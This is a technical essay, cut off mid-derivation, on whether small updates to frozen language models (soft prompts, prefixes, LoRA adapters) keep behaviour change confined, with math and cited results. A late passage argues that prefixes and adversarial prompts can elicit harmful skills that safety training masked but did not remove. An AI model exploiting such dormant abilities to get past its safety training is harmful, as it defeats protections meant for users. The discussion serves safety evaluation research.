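# Parameter locality and behavioral locality in models with frozen core weights

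## Where a model is changed and where it behaves differently

A language model has billions of weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine its output for any input. After release, developers often want to change some of those outputs so that the model handles a new task, drops an outdated fact, or suits one customer. They can retrain all the weights, or hold nearly all of them fixed and train a small addition. Training the small addition takes much less computation. Many people also expect it to be safer because they assume that changing only a small part of the model will have a confined effect.

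That reasoning links two different properties. Parameter locality concerns how much of the model an update changes, while behavioral locality concerns which inputs get different outputs afterward. An update can have either property without the other.

### From weights to next-token probabilities

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and revise that vector through a stack of layers. The attention part of a layer updates the vector at each position using information from other positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately.

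At the top of the stack the last position holds a vector $h$, and the model multiplies $h$ by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. Some models also add a constant to each token's score, the output bias, so that the logit of token $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

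Raising a single logit by $c$ therefore multiplies that token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by exactly $e^c$, whatever the other logits are.

Fine-tuning means further training on new data. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes it as starting from the pretrained parameters and taking gradient steps that raise the log-probability of the wanted output given its context. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The alternative is to freeze most of them. The frozen core is the set of weights that later updates leave unchanged, and the trainable part is whatever an update may change or add, such as some vectors, a small matrix, or a few biases. The training objective is the same in both cases, but freezing leaves the optimizer fewer numbers to adjust.

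### Three small trainable parts

A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors placed before the input. With an ordinary text prompt, the model looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. The vectors in a soft prompt are trained directly, so they need not correspond to any real token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for T5, a family of Google language models, and froze everything else. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a five-vector prompt had 20,480 trained numbers per task.

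A prefix extends the same idea to the whole stack by placing trained vectors before the content at every attention layer, whereas a soft prompt appears only at the input layer. Later positions can attend to the prefix as if it were earlier text. Li and Liang trained a prefix with about 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-2 and got results comparable to full fine-tuning at describing data tables in words. On news summarization, the prefix scored somewhat lower than full fine-tuning (35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary). They also point out that the prefix always comes before the content and so affects every activation to its right, whatever the prefix's size.

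A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, works on the weight matrices themselves. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a matrix $W$ and add the product of two thin trained matrices, so that a layer computes

$$(W + BA)\,x$$

in place of $Wx$. If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is small. The adapter then has $2dr$ trainable numbers against $d^2$ in $W$. (For a rectangular matrix the count is $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives it.) GPT-3 has $d = 12{,}288$, so a rank-4 adapter on one square matrix has 98,304 numbers against roughly 151 million. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the adapter does nothing. Once training ends, developers can add $BA$ into $W$ and run the model at its original speed, and they can later subtract $BA$ to get $W$ back.

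### Why freeze the core

The clearest reason to freeze the core weights is that it saves storage and memory. Hu and colleagues cut the stored update for GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank-4 adapters on some of its attention matrices. A hundred customized versions then take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Small updates also make it practical to keep users' data separate. Li and Liang suggest training a prefix for each user on only that user's data.

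A more interesting reason to freeze the weights is to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material changes weights that older skills depend on and can make those skills worse. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main risks of full fine-tuning, along with unintended drift in behavior. It adds that full fine-tuning is hard to reverse, while methods that leave the original weights alone are easy to undo.

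Both reasons matter more to people who want models to keep learning after release. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes robot controllers that store each new experience in its own slot on top of a frozen model, so adding one changes no existing parameters. Across a sequence of five simulated environments, performance on earlier environments fell by 0.5 percentage points on average, and 2.1% of earlier tasks lost more than 5 points. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses a similar method for software agents. Each lesson from a mistake becomes a separate adapter, while the base model and all earlier adapters stay frozen. The paper concludes from this that a new lesson cannot overwrite old behavior.

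A developer who has spent months evaluating a model would like the results to remain valid after an update, but freezing the core weights doesn't guarantee this. Freezing preserves the stored weights, while whether the behavior survives depends on when the added parameters run. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) points out that LoRA and similar adapters run on every input, so the adapted model is a different function everywhere. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* protects old behavior largely through a rule that sends every task to the unchanged base model first and loads an adapter only for a retry after a mistake. A rule that decides for each input whether the update applies is called a gate, and an adapter without one lacks this protection.

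Some people who build on fixed models don't assume that fixed weights are enough to preserve behavior. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) studies systems in which the model's weights never change and only the surrounding software does (its memory, tools and instructions). Each proposed change must pass a check that what worked before still works.

### Definitions of the two localities

Write $\theta$ for the original parameters and $\theta'$ for the parameters after the update. Parameter locality comes in two forms:

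- The update is sparse if it changes or adds at most $k$ numbers, with $k$ far smaller than the size of the model.
- The update is low-rank if it changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most $r$.

A low-rank update need not be sparse, since a rank-1 update usually changes every entry of the matrix. A sparse update can also have full rank, as when a nonzero constant is added to the diagonal of a $d \times d$ matrix, which changes only $d$ entries. Soft prompts and bias updates are local in the sense that they are sparse, and LoRA updates are local in the sense that they are low-rank.

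Behavioral locality needs a set of off-target inputs, meaning inputs where the developers did not intend the update to change anything. Call this set $O$. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the model's output distribution on input $x$, and let $D$ be a distance between distributions. Total variation is a convenient choice: it runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any event. The update is behaviorally local to within $\epsilon$ if

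$$D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\theta'}(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in O.$$

The change in outputs on $O$ is the spillover. With $\epsilon = 0$ there is none at all.

Choosing $O$ takes judgment. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about where a person works. A question about that person's colleague is plainly off-target, but the answer to which city the person commutes to should probably change too, so an edit that leaves the old city in place is arguably incomplete. Some apparent spillover therefore reflects disagreement about what belongs in $O$.

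The condition above is a worst-case condition because it must hold for every off-target input. A weaker condition requires only that the average distance over some test distribution $\mu$ on $O$ stay below $\epsilon$. Worst-case locality implies average locality for any $\mu$, but the converse is false. For example, an update that completely reverses the answer to one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else has an average distance of 0.0001 and a worst-case distance of 1. An average bound does limit how common large changes are, since at most a fraction $\epsilon/t$ of inputs, weighted by $\mu$, can have a distance greater than $t$, but it doesn't identify those inputs. This matters little if future users behave like the test set, but a lot if someone is searching for the bad prompt.

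Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so in practice experiments estimate the average change in behavior. A claim about the worst case usually has to come from an argument about how the system works, for example that on certain inputs the original computation runs with nothing added.

### The usual measures

Edit specificity comes from research on model editing, which tries to change single facts by rewriting a few weights. The standard test, which *CounterMoral* (2026) describes, uses about ten "neighbourhood" prompts per edit that are similar to the edited case but outside its scope, and counts how often the answer stays the same. A looser variant only compares two candidate answers. For example, after an edit that moves one employee from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model should still rate Illinois as likelier than Massachusetts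 for a colleague.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, use a related score, boundedness, to check whether a model withholds a newly learned behavior on look-alike prompts where it does not apply. They report it separately from whether the model learned the behavior at all, and the two results can differ widely. When they trained LoRA adapters across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B to attach made-up words to existing concepts, the model answered 99.7% of direct and reworded questions correctly but only 39.7% of the look-alikes.

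Developers also compare benchmark scores before and after an update. This takes little effort and catches broad damage, but it can miss smaller changes, because a score can hold steady while some answers improve and others get worse.

Comparing a model's outputs before and after an edit requires no reference answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that specificity should mean the deviation between these outputs. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ for old probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$, and with the overlap between the old and new lists of most likely tokens.

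In their results, how much editing appeared to affect other facts depended heavily on the measure. They edited 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, a method that rewrites feed-forward weights in a few layers. On off-target questions, the two-candidate score fell only slightly, from 89.3% before the edits to 87.7% after, but the most likely next token matched the original on only 76.8% of questions. They then varied the strength of the penalty that protects other facts by a factor of 10,000. The two-candidate score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while next-token agreement ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

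The stricter measure is also flawed, because it covers only the token right after the question. It counts a harmless change of opening word as a change and misses a wrong answer that starts with the correct word. Still, a model's outputs can clearly change a good deal despite a report of "almost no loss of specificity."

### Neither locality implies the other

For a small update with wide effects, take a model with an output bias for each token and add 5 to one of them. This is about as parameter-local as an update can be, since one number out of billions changes. Suppose the developer did this because, on one particular question, the right answer was a token with a probability of 1%. The new probability is

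$$\frac{0.01 \cdot e^5}{0.01 \cdot e^5 + 0.99} \approx 0.60.$$

The edit has worked. But the bias enters the calculation on every input, and $e^5$ is about 148, so the token's odds are now 148 times higher everywhere. What this does to the probability depends on where it started:

| Probability before | Probability after adding 5 to the bias |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 7.6% | 92.4% |
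| 50% | 99.3% |

The change is unnoticeable on an unrelated question, where the token had a one-in-a-billion chance, but the model will now often give the token as its answer to questions where it was already a plausible wrong answer. The worst case, in the third row, is a shift of about 85 percentage points. A benchmark made mostly of unrelated questions could miss these errors, which a test on closely related questions would find.

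This holds for any model that ends in a softmax over biased logits. Some deployed models have no output biases, so the developer would have to add one, but the arithmetic is the same. The problem depends on where the edited parameters are as well as how many there are. *HypoLoop* (2026), on choosing where to edit a model, notes that with the same parameter budget, an edit at the output layer can shift a prediction bias, while an internal edit can change how the model separates one kind of input from another.

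In the other direction, a huge change to the weights can leave behavior exactly as it was. A feed-forward layer with $H$ hidden units computes a sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, $a_j$ holds its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Renumber the units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, and the same terms appear in a different order. The sum does not change for any $x$. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives this identity for the feed-forward layer of a transformer, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the matching one for attention heads. So it covers deployed transformers as well as toy networks.

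At GPT-3's width, a feed-forward layer of the usual size, four times as wide, has 49,152 hidden units and about 1.2 billion weights. A renumbering that moves every unit changes practically all of these weights, and in general the change to each matrix has full rank, so the update is neither sparse nor low-rank. Behaviorally it is perfectly local, with $\epsilon = 0$ apart from finite-precision rounding. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) calls two parameter settings behaviorally equivalent when they give the same predictions, and counts $h!$ equivalent settings for a layer of $h$ interchangeable units. There are even more if $\sigma$ is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying a ReLU unit's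 incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 also leaves the function unchanged. Two sets of weights can therefore be arbitrarily far apart and still compute the same function.

Even if training does not renumber hidden units, the evidence is mixed on whether small changes in weights during training go with small changes in behavior. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked how far networks moved in weights and in behavior as they trained, and found no consistent positive correlation between the two. The relation changed over the course of training and differed between short and long time scales. Those networks predate today's large language models, so this is weak evidence about an adapter on a current system.

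Chindemi and Grewe (2026) point out in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* that one parameter in an ordinary network may contribute to many computations, depending on the input. Methods such as LoRA restrict which parameters training can change, but they do not limit those parameters to one function, so an adapter trained to fix one skill can change another that uses the same layers.

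## What a soft prompt or prefix can change inside a frozen transformer

The trained vectors in a soft prompt or prefix can affect the content (the user's input and the model's response) only through attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) used this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to derive exactly what a prefix does to a single attention head. Their formula holds for any transformer with standard softmax attention, whatever its weights.

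### One attention head, with and without a prefix

Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel. A head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ from the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, and a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$ from the vector at each position $j$. The match between query and key gives a score, $m_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$, leaving out a fixed scaling constant. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

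$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{m_{ir}}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Now put one trained vector $s$ before the content. The frozen matrices give it a key and a value like any other position, so it gets a score $m_{is} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K s)$. The numerators for the content tokens stay the same, because neither the matrices nor the content vectors have changed. The denominator gains one term. The attention that goes to the prefix is therefore

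$$a_i = \frac{e^{m_{is}}}{e^{m_{is}} + \sum_r e^{m_{ir}}}$$

and the content tokens share the remaining $1 - a_i$ in their old proportions, so $A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)A_{ij}$. Putting this into the weighted average gives the new output:

$$t'_i = a_i\, W_V s + (1-a_i)\, t_i$$

Full fine-tuning can change $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which changes the softmax numerators and can make a head attend to different tokens. A prefix can't change these numerators within its own layer, so if a head gives one word twice as much attention as another, it will still do so with any prefix.

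A prefix can change a head's output greatly even though it preserves the ratios between the content tokens' attention weights. Suppose a head gives three content tokens attention of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes 0.9. The content tokens now get 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and 90% of the output's weight is on $W_V s$, which does not depend on the input. Take one coordinate of the output, and say the prefix's value there is 10. Two inputs that used to produce 2 and −2 now produce 9.2 and 8.8, so the rest of the model receives values 0.4 apart instead of 4, on top of a constant 9. The limit on attention patterns therefore does not limit how far behavior can move, and it is not a safety guarantee.

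The attention $a_i$ depends on the input through the query, so a prefix could in principle be behaviorally local, with a strong effect on the intended inputs and almost none elsewhere. For instance, if the prefix's score is 10 below the logarithm of the content's total, it gets about 0.005% of the attention. But the exponential in the formula is never zero, so a prefix always has some effect, and ordinary training on the target task doesn't optimize for a small $a_i$ on off-target inputs.

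A prefix's influence also depends on the length of the input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, point out that the prefix and the content compete inside the same softmax. If each content token contributes 0.1 to the denominator and the prefix contributes 9, the prefix gets 90% of the attention on a 10-token question and about 8% on a 1,000-token document. Testing a prefix only on short questions therefore shows developers fairly little about its effect on long inputs.

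All of this also applies to soft prompts and ordinary text prompts, such as system prompts, that come before the content. Earlier positions in a language model never receive information from later ones, so the vectors at the prompt positions are the same for every input at every layer. Petrov and colleagues therefore treat both kinds of prompt as special cases of a prefix, with less freedom because the frozen model computes their deeper vectors. If a soft prompt comes after the content, its deeper vectors depend on that content, so the argument doesn't apply.

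### Longer prefixes

With $n$ prefix vectors, the added part of the output becomes a mixture of $n$ fixed vectors:

$$t'_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, W_V s_j + \Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\Big)\, t_i$$

The bias now lies in a subspace of at most $n$ dimensions, and the input determines where in that subspace it falls. *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (Le, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes the prefix vectors as extra "experts" in a mixture. Each expert's output is the same for every input, and the input changes only its weight.

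In practice, trained prefixes seem to use little of this flexibility. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 on a dataset of texts labeled by emotion and recorded how the last input token divided its prefix attention among the ten vectors. In the first layer the division was nearly the same for every input, so the ten vectors acted like one. The division varied more in some layers, and in the third layer the attention to three of the ten vectors ranged widely. A division that hardly changes with the input is unhelpful for behavioral locality, because the prefix then pushes on-target and off-target inputs in almost the same direction, and only the size of the push can differ.

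Petrov and colleagues guess that the cause is a conflict within the vector, which must both attract attention through $W_K$ and set the direction through $W_V$. Le and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In the usual training method, from Li and Liang, a small network generates each prefix key and value from one shared vector. Le and colleagues prove, for a simplified regression model of a single head, that this sharing lets the estimated prefix converge faster than training keys and values separately, and their experiments on images and text also favor sharing. So using one vector for both isn't harmful in general. Labeling emotions may simply need only one shift in the activations.

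### What happens in later layers

The derivation assumed that the content vectors entering the layer were unchanged, which is guaranteed only at the first attention layer. Petrov and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's language model LLaMA, using a one-vector prefix, one head in the first layer and one test sentence. The attention over the content matched the original after rescaling, and the formula correctly predicted the head's output. This confirms the algebra, but the second layer receives $t'_i$ rather than $t_i$.

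They also work through the second layer in a stripped-down model without feed-forward layers, normalization or residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Write $\mu = W_V s$ for the vector that the first layer's prefix adds, and $H = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the second layer's frozen matrices. The second layer's score for positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + a_j(1-a_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

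Only the last term is the original score, and the prefix has shrunk it. If $a = 0.9$ at every position, the first two terms are the same for all $j$ and cancel in the softmax, leaving 0.01 times the old score plus $0.09\,\mu^\top H t_j$. A second-layer head that used to split its attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would now split it 0.336, 0.334 and 0.330 if the added term were zero. If $\mu^\top H t_j$ were 20 for the third token and 0 for the others, the third token would go from least attended to most attended, with 75% of the attention, even though no prefix was trained in that layer. In real models, residual connections reduce this shrinking because they carry the original vectors past the attention block.

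A prefix can change what later layers attend to, but it has less freedom than full fine-tuning, because each new term depends on one position at a time and the only term that relates the contents of two positions still uses the frozen $H$. Petrov and colleagues take this as a sign that prefixes remain less expressive in deep models, but they don't prove it.

Wang and colleagues present their results as a correction, arguing that the attention limit describes shallow transformers and not today's deep ones. Their heatmaps of the final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat show that prefix-tuning clearly changes the attention among real tokens. The evidence is thin because the heatmaps cover only two inputs, one from the training task and one from a different task. But the two-layer formula predicts this result, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis.

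They also trained several small updates to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on emotion labeling. They then compared the model's internal vectors at layer 18 before and after each update, using questions from TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark that is off-target for an emotion classifier. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when the vectors for different inputs keep the same geometry relative to each other.

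| Update | Similarity to the original model |
|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 0.998 |
| Prefix, 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix, 32 vectors | 0.824 |
| Prefix, 64 vectors | 0.796 |

Scaling every layer-18 vector by the same factor and adding the same bias would have left this score at 1, so the drop means that the prefix affected different questions differently. The table covers one model and one training task, and it doesn't measure spillover directly because it compares internal vectors, not outputs. Still, the prefix, which left all the weights unchanged, disturbed the model's internals on unrelated questions far more than the update that modified weight matrices.

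### Small transformers that sort and count

Petrov and colleagues tested the practical consequences on transformers small enough to inspect. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When they adapted it to sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85%, while a one-vector prefix scored 0% across ten random seeds. The attention patterns explain the prefix's failure. The pretrained head attends first to the smallest digits, but descending order requires it to attend first to the largest, and a prefix can't make that kind of change in its own layer. This setting is the most favorable to the theory because a one-layer model has no later layer in which the prefix could rearrange attention.

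A second model had four heads and trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task applied, so the model scored about 25% on each. Training a one-vector prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on each of the others to 1% or less. The heads had already learned attention patterns for all four tasks, with some attending to small digits, some to large ones and some to the digits in order. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the prefix's constant bias selects the task for the feed-forward layer that follows. Consistent with this, the attention outputs for ten test sequences clustered by task when a prefix was present, but showed no relation to the upcoming answer without one.

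Prefixes could also combine skills. Petrov and colleagues pretrained a bigger model on the same four tasks (they describe it as having 40 layers, possibly a slip for 4). With a twelve-vector prefix, the model sorted digits upward and then added one with 93% accuracy, though it had never seen the two steps as a single task. On the "double histogram", which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1), the prefix reached 1%. The small number of trained values can't be the reason, since a low-rank adapter with the same number reached 92% in a 4-layer model with the same pretraining.

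A small transformer memorized German translations of 4,921 English words almost perfectly. A 66-vector prefix trained on the Spanish translations then got 0.18% of them right, about ten words that English and Spanish spell alike. A low-rank adapter with a similar number of trained values got 94.8%. The test used the training words, so it measures only memorization.

In their larger follow-up runs, with 4, 16 and 32 layers and prefixes of up to 100 vectors, no prefix produced the double histogram. But the longest prefix reached about 50% in the 16- and 32-layer models on a related task, zeroing out the digits that occur fewer than $N$ times. That task isn't a combination of the pretraining tasks either, and Petrov and colleagues concede that combining skills may not fully explain which tasks work. In the 32-layer model, a 50-vector prefix failed to elicit three of the four tasks the model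 had been trained to do, though this was a single run.

### Eliciting a skill and learning one

Petrov and colleagues conclude from these tests that a prefix can elicit and combine skills the pretrained model already has, but may not be able to teach it a new one. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues make this distinction more precise in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that has trained on many tasks and uses the context, including the prompt, as evidence about which task it faces. If the target task had nonzero probability during pretraining, some sequence of ordinary tokens makes the predictions of an ideal predictor of this kind nearly optimal for that task, though real models only approximate this ideal.

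They tested this by pretraining a one-layer transformer on flips of coins with any bias between 0 and 1, then tuning it to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A six-vector soft prompt made its predictions optimal, but the best prompt of six ordinary tokens did not. Then they changed the target to a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. No prompt reached the optimum, even with 25 soft vectors, while full fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter did. The model had seen both kinds of coin in pretraining, but more evidence narrows its estimate toward one value, and this task requires two separate candidates with nothing in between. Having every component skill is therefore not always enough for a prompt to work, although it was enough for sorting and then adding one.

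A further result makes "existing skill" harder to define. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing at all. The prompts brought it close to optimal predictions on the two-coin task, although performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The random network evidently contained computations that a well-chosen vector could put to use. What a prompt can elicit is thus a matter of what the frozen weights are able to compute, which may be a good deal more than anyone trained them to do. (Specially constructed weights take this to an extreme, where a few vectors can select almost any behavior.)

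The most recent test on a larger model is more favorable to prefixes. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning examples. The model scored 41.92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, which was higher than with either a low-rank adapter or full supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On AIME competition mathematics, accuracy with the prefix stayed at the baseline of about 13%, while the methods that change weights lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues say that the model "can learn to reason" this way, but their main experiments don't separate learning from eliciting. An instruction-tuned model can already do some reasoning, and a prefix that made it apply that reasoning more consistently would produce the same gain.

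Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix can add more new directions to an attention layer's output than a low-rank adapter can, when the prefix has more vectors than the adapter's rank or the input's variety allows. This is compatible with the earlier result from Petrov and colleagues, which concerns the tokens a head can attend to rather than the number of directions available for a fixed input.

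### When the unwanted behavior is an existing skill

Petrov and colleagues draw two conclusions about safety. One is that prompts and prefixes won't make a model lose its pretrained skills. This is right in the sense that removing the prefix restores the original model. But with the prefix in place, the four-task model scored almost nothing on three tasks it could still perform without it, so those skills are unavailable to users while the prefix is installed.

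They also conclude that prompts and prefixes may be unable to steer a model toward new harmful behavior. Because adversarial prompts, strings of text that get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests, do succeed, they infer that current alignment methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them." This inference depends on prompts being unable to teach large models new skills, but they say they mostly studied toy problems.

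If the inference is right, a prefix's inability to learn new attention patterns gives little protection against harmful behavior the model has already learned. A model pretrained on web text has probably seen plenty of insults, scams and malicious code. Safety training can make it stop producing these without deleting the ability, and prefixes are best at eliciting such dormant abilities. In the four-task model, a single vector raised performance on descending sort from about 25% to 90%. The structural limit would not have prevented this if descending sort had been the forbidden behavior, though the parallel is loose because no one had trained that model to avoid the task. The limit could matter for a behavior that needs something the model lacks, such as facts it never saw. It is less reassuring for a harmful task made of harmless parts, since prefixes can combine known skills.

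Petrov and colleagues also propose that if prefix-tuning for a task fails, the model likely lacks a key skill for it. But a failed prefix may simply have trained badly, so a developer can't use the failure to show that a dangerous ability is absent. Petrov and colleagues' own 32-layer model failed under one prefix on tasks it had certainly learned. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on emotion labeling with one example per class, and got 5.6% with a prefix and 36.2% with a low-rank adapter. Eliciting a behavior with a prefix does show that the frozen weights can produce it.

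## How much behavior prompts can reach in theory

Genewein and colleagues' random network suggests that prompts can draw out behavior nobody trained into a frozen core. How far this goes is partly a mathematical question, and the published answers look contradictory. Some theorems establish universality, meaning that for every function in a stated class there is a prompt that makes the model approximate it. Others establish that most behaviors are out of reach. The theorems are compatible because they make claims about different cores:

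- **Some core.** There is a set of weights such that every target in the class has a prompt that works.
- **Any core.** Whatever the weights are, there are targets that no prompt of a given length reaches.
- **This core.** For the weights that a developer has deployed and one unwanted behavior, no prompt that users can supply produces it.

A safety guarantee is a claim about this core, and nearly all the theorems are claims about some core or any core.

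### Counting prompts and behaviors

In a deterministic model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, where the prompt, the user's input and the response are one token each, a behavior is a table that lists a response for every input. There are $V^V$ such tables but only $V$ prompts, and each prompt fixes one table, so prompts can select at most $V$ of them. With a three-token vocabulary, that is 3 tables out of 27. With 32,000 tokens, it is 32,000 out of a number with about 144,000 digits. Prompts of $n$ tokens can select at most $V^n$ tables, so reaching every table requires prompts of at least $V$ tokens. This argument, from Petrov and colleagues, doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds for any core.

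The limit doesn't apply to a trained vector, because its coordinates are real numbers. Petrov and colleagues construct a small transformer, with one attention layer and a three-layer feed-forward network, that a single vector can steer to any of the $V^V$ tables. The vector stores the table itself. If the response to input $x$ should be token $m(x)$, then coordinate $x$ of the vector is $m(x)/V$. For three tokens, the table that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 becomes $(2/3,\ 1,\ 1/3)$. Given input 2, the network looks up the second coordinate and converts it back to token 3. The frozen weights hold only this lookup procedure, so the theorem shows that some core can be steered this way, not that every core can.

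The construction also relies on exact arithmetic. Specifying one of the $32{,}000^{32{,}000}$ tables takes about 479,000 bits, so a vector stored at 16 bits per number would need almost 30,000 coordinates, more than twice GPT-3's 12,288. The counting limit therefore still applies to trained vectors on real hardware, though it is far higher than for tokens.

Petrov and colleagues also counted outputs on a trained core, LLaMA-7B. Prompting it with each of its 32,000 tokens gave 24,426 different completions. By varying one trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without exhausting the possibilities. A single token could select at most 32,000, so a vector can produce outputs from this core that no single token can. The 46,812 sequences are a tiny share of the roughly $10^{45}$ possible ones, but the count is only a lower bound and doesn't show that any particular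 sequence is out of reach.

### Cores built to be prompted

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that soft prompts can make a single transformer approximate any Lipschitz function, meaning one whose output changes at most $L$ times as much as its input. For any $L$ and any error $\epsilon > 0$, there is one transformer that can approximate every such function to within $\epsilon$, with only the soft prompt changing from one function to the next.

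Their proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and assigns each function its own prompt. It then chooses weights that identify the function from the prompt and apply it to the input. For example, if inputs and outputs are single numbers rounded to ten levels, there are $10^{10}$ functions, and a prompt of ten numbers with ten levels each is enough to index them. The core must be able to compute all of these functions, and the prompt only selects one.

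The error in this theorem is averaged over inputs, so a prompted model that satisfies the theorem could still be badly wrong on a small set of inputs. Average measures of behavioral locality have the same weakness.

The catalogue also becomes enormous for realistic inputs. An input of $m$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each, rounded to steps of $\delta$, needs $m/\delta^{dm}$ prompt vectors to index every function. For one vector of 768 coordinates and ten levels per coordinate, that is $10^{768}$. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar estimate for a later construction, which Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues published in 2025. At the width of BERT-base (768 dimensions), that construction needs a prompt length of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorize two input–output pairs, each two tokens long. This holds even with an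 error tolerance of 30, about as large as the longest embedded vectors in that model. The estimate is for the length that one proof uses, and a shorter prompt might be enough, but a universality theorem of this kind implies nothing about prompts that anyone could write or train.

Other constructions need far smaller models or far fewer prompt tokens. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up by Petrov and coauthors, shows that prefixing a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, the transformer's depth grows linearly with the sequence length. Despite the word "pretrained" in its title, Meyer and colleagues count the paper among the studies that design the weights to suit prompting. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly reduces the number of prompt tokens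 its own approach needs by using an eight-layer transformer with a special activation function in the first layer.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Qiu and coauthors that prompting is Turing complete for a suitably constructed transformer, meaning that with the right prompt it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. The transformer is built to interpret its prompt as a program, much as an ordinary computer with fixed circuits runs whatever program is in its memory.

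### Cores with random weights

All these cores are contrived, so one might hope that prompts can do much less with ordinary weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) weakens that hope by proving universality for almost any core of a certain simple type. The network has one attention head, takes a single vector $x$ as input, and returns one number.

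To approximate a function $f$, take sample points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with known values $y_i = f(x_i)$. A classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, predicts $f(x)$ by averaging the known values and giving more weight to nearby points:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

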